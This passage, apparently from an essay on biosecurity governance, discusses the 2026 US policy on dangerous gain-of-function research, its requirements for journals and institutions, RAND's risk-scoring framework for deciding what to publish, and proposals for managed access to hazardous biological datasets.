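| Making the virus, if it could turn out to be more dangerous in a listed way | Allowed only after review by an independent board |
| Making the virus, if the project seeks such a result or runs a substantial risk of it | Prohibited |

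The line is easy to apply, unlike the rest of the policy. It also fits the view that a design is harmless until somebody makes it. But it leaves a gap if the dangerous product is the design itself, or a model that can produce many more, because an American grantee may publish either. The 2026 policy no longer encourages oversight of such models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office is instead to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

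Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences. A computational biologist who only trains models may therefore still have to confirm in writing that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy gives journals only advice. They "should consider" setting up a review procedure for papers on potentially dangerous work, and editors could examine such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter. The government has more control over researchers. A project's plan for reducing risks can include telling the publisher about a paper before submitting it, and this becomes mandatory once the plan is a term of the grant. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding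 and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The statement that institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" could matter a good deal to anyone publishing data. It does not specify who decides which information compromises national security. A cautious university lawyer could read it as a duty to vet papers and datasets, although NSDD-189 is a reason to doubt that reading. The agencies will have to settle the question in their guidance.

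The suspensions that began in 2025 continue until each agency has issued its guidance and the new review system exists. About 40 projects were still on hold in September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Around half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions restrict experiments rather than data, but they also leave laboratories without results from those experiments to share.

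### RAND's guidelines for deciding what to publish

The policy leaves most decisions about publication to institutions. Nine months earlier, RAND had written a procedure for making such decisions because its centre for biological risks needed one for its own work, which includes AI and biology. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, which asks researchers to complete two forms. They submit the first with the project proposal; it has ten questions and takes less than half an hour. They complete the second within eight weeks of starting the project or by its midpoint, whichever comes first; it has 16 questions and takes about an hour. They go through both forms again at the end of the project, before they publish.

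They score the likelihood of misuse and the harm it would do from 1 to 5. A grid then turns the two scores into a recommendation:

| Risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on and publish |
| Intermediate | Publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

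The procedure takes little effort, and it makes people think about publication before they have results they are eager to announce. The bird flu dispute was difficult partly because the board saw the papers only after the experiments were over.

The scores are less convincing. In one worked example, a project scores 3 for likelihood, roughly an even chance, and 2 for harm, the second-lowest level. Those scores lead to a recommendation to publish without the methods or the sensitive data, which seems too strict for a small harm. The grid can also give too little weight to rare disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that it puts a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance in the same box, though one is a hundred times the other, and they advise reviewers to use their own judgement for unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Those outcomes are the main reason to have the procedure, so the reviewers' judgement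 matters more than the scores.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which took methods from articles in leading journals, has been cited as evidence that open publication can be dangerous. But the programme never produced the mass attack it was meant for, so it is also evidence that published methods are not enough to carry one out.

### Reviewers without authority

These guidelines bind only RAND, whose leaders make the final decision with advice from outside experts. Atanda and colleagues accept that self-regulation can fall short, and the history of the American advisory board supports them. They cite Snyder and others, who argue that the government meant the board to give scientists technical help with difficult experiments, but seldom consulted it and stopped using it this way after the 2012 dispute. The board itself has said that earlier federal reviews caught only a small fraction of the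 relevant work.

The 2025 proteins paper is a partial answer to this criticism. The authors waited even though nobody had the authority to make them, because they had started the project to fix the problem and early disclosure would have harmed their partners. A scientist racing a rival to publish has neither reason to wait. If one journal insists on restrictions, an author can try another or post the paper online, and a voluntary system cannot prevent that.

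Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would use federal funding to give reviewers more power. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, she recommends that CAISI identify the new biological datasets that could increase pandemic risk, and that scientists accept managed access to them as a condition of receiving federal grants or using government-funded computers. This condition would bind hurried scientists as well as careful ones, but not Microsoft or any other company that pays for its own research and computing.
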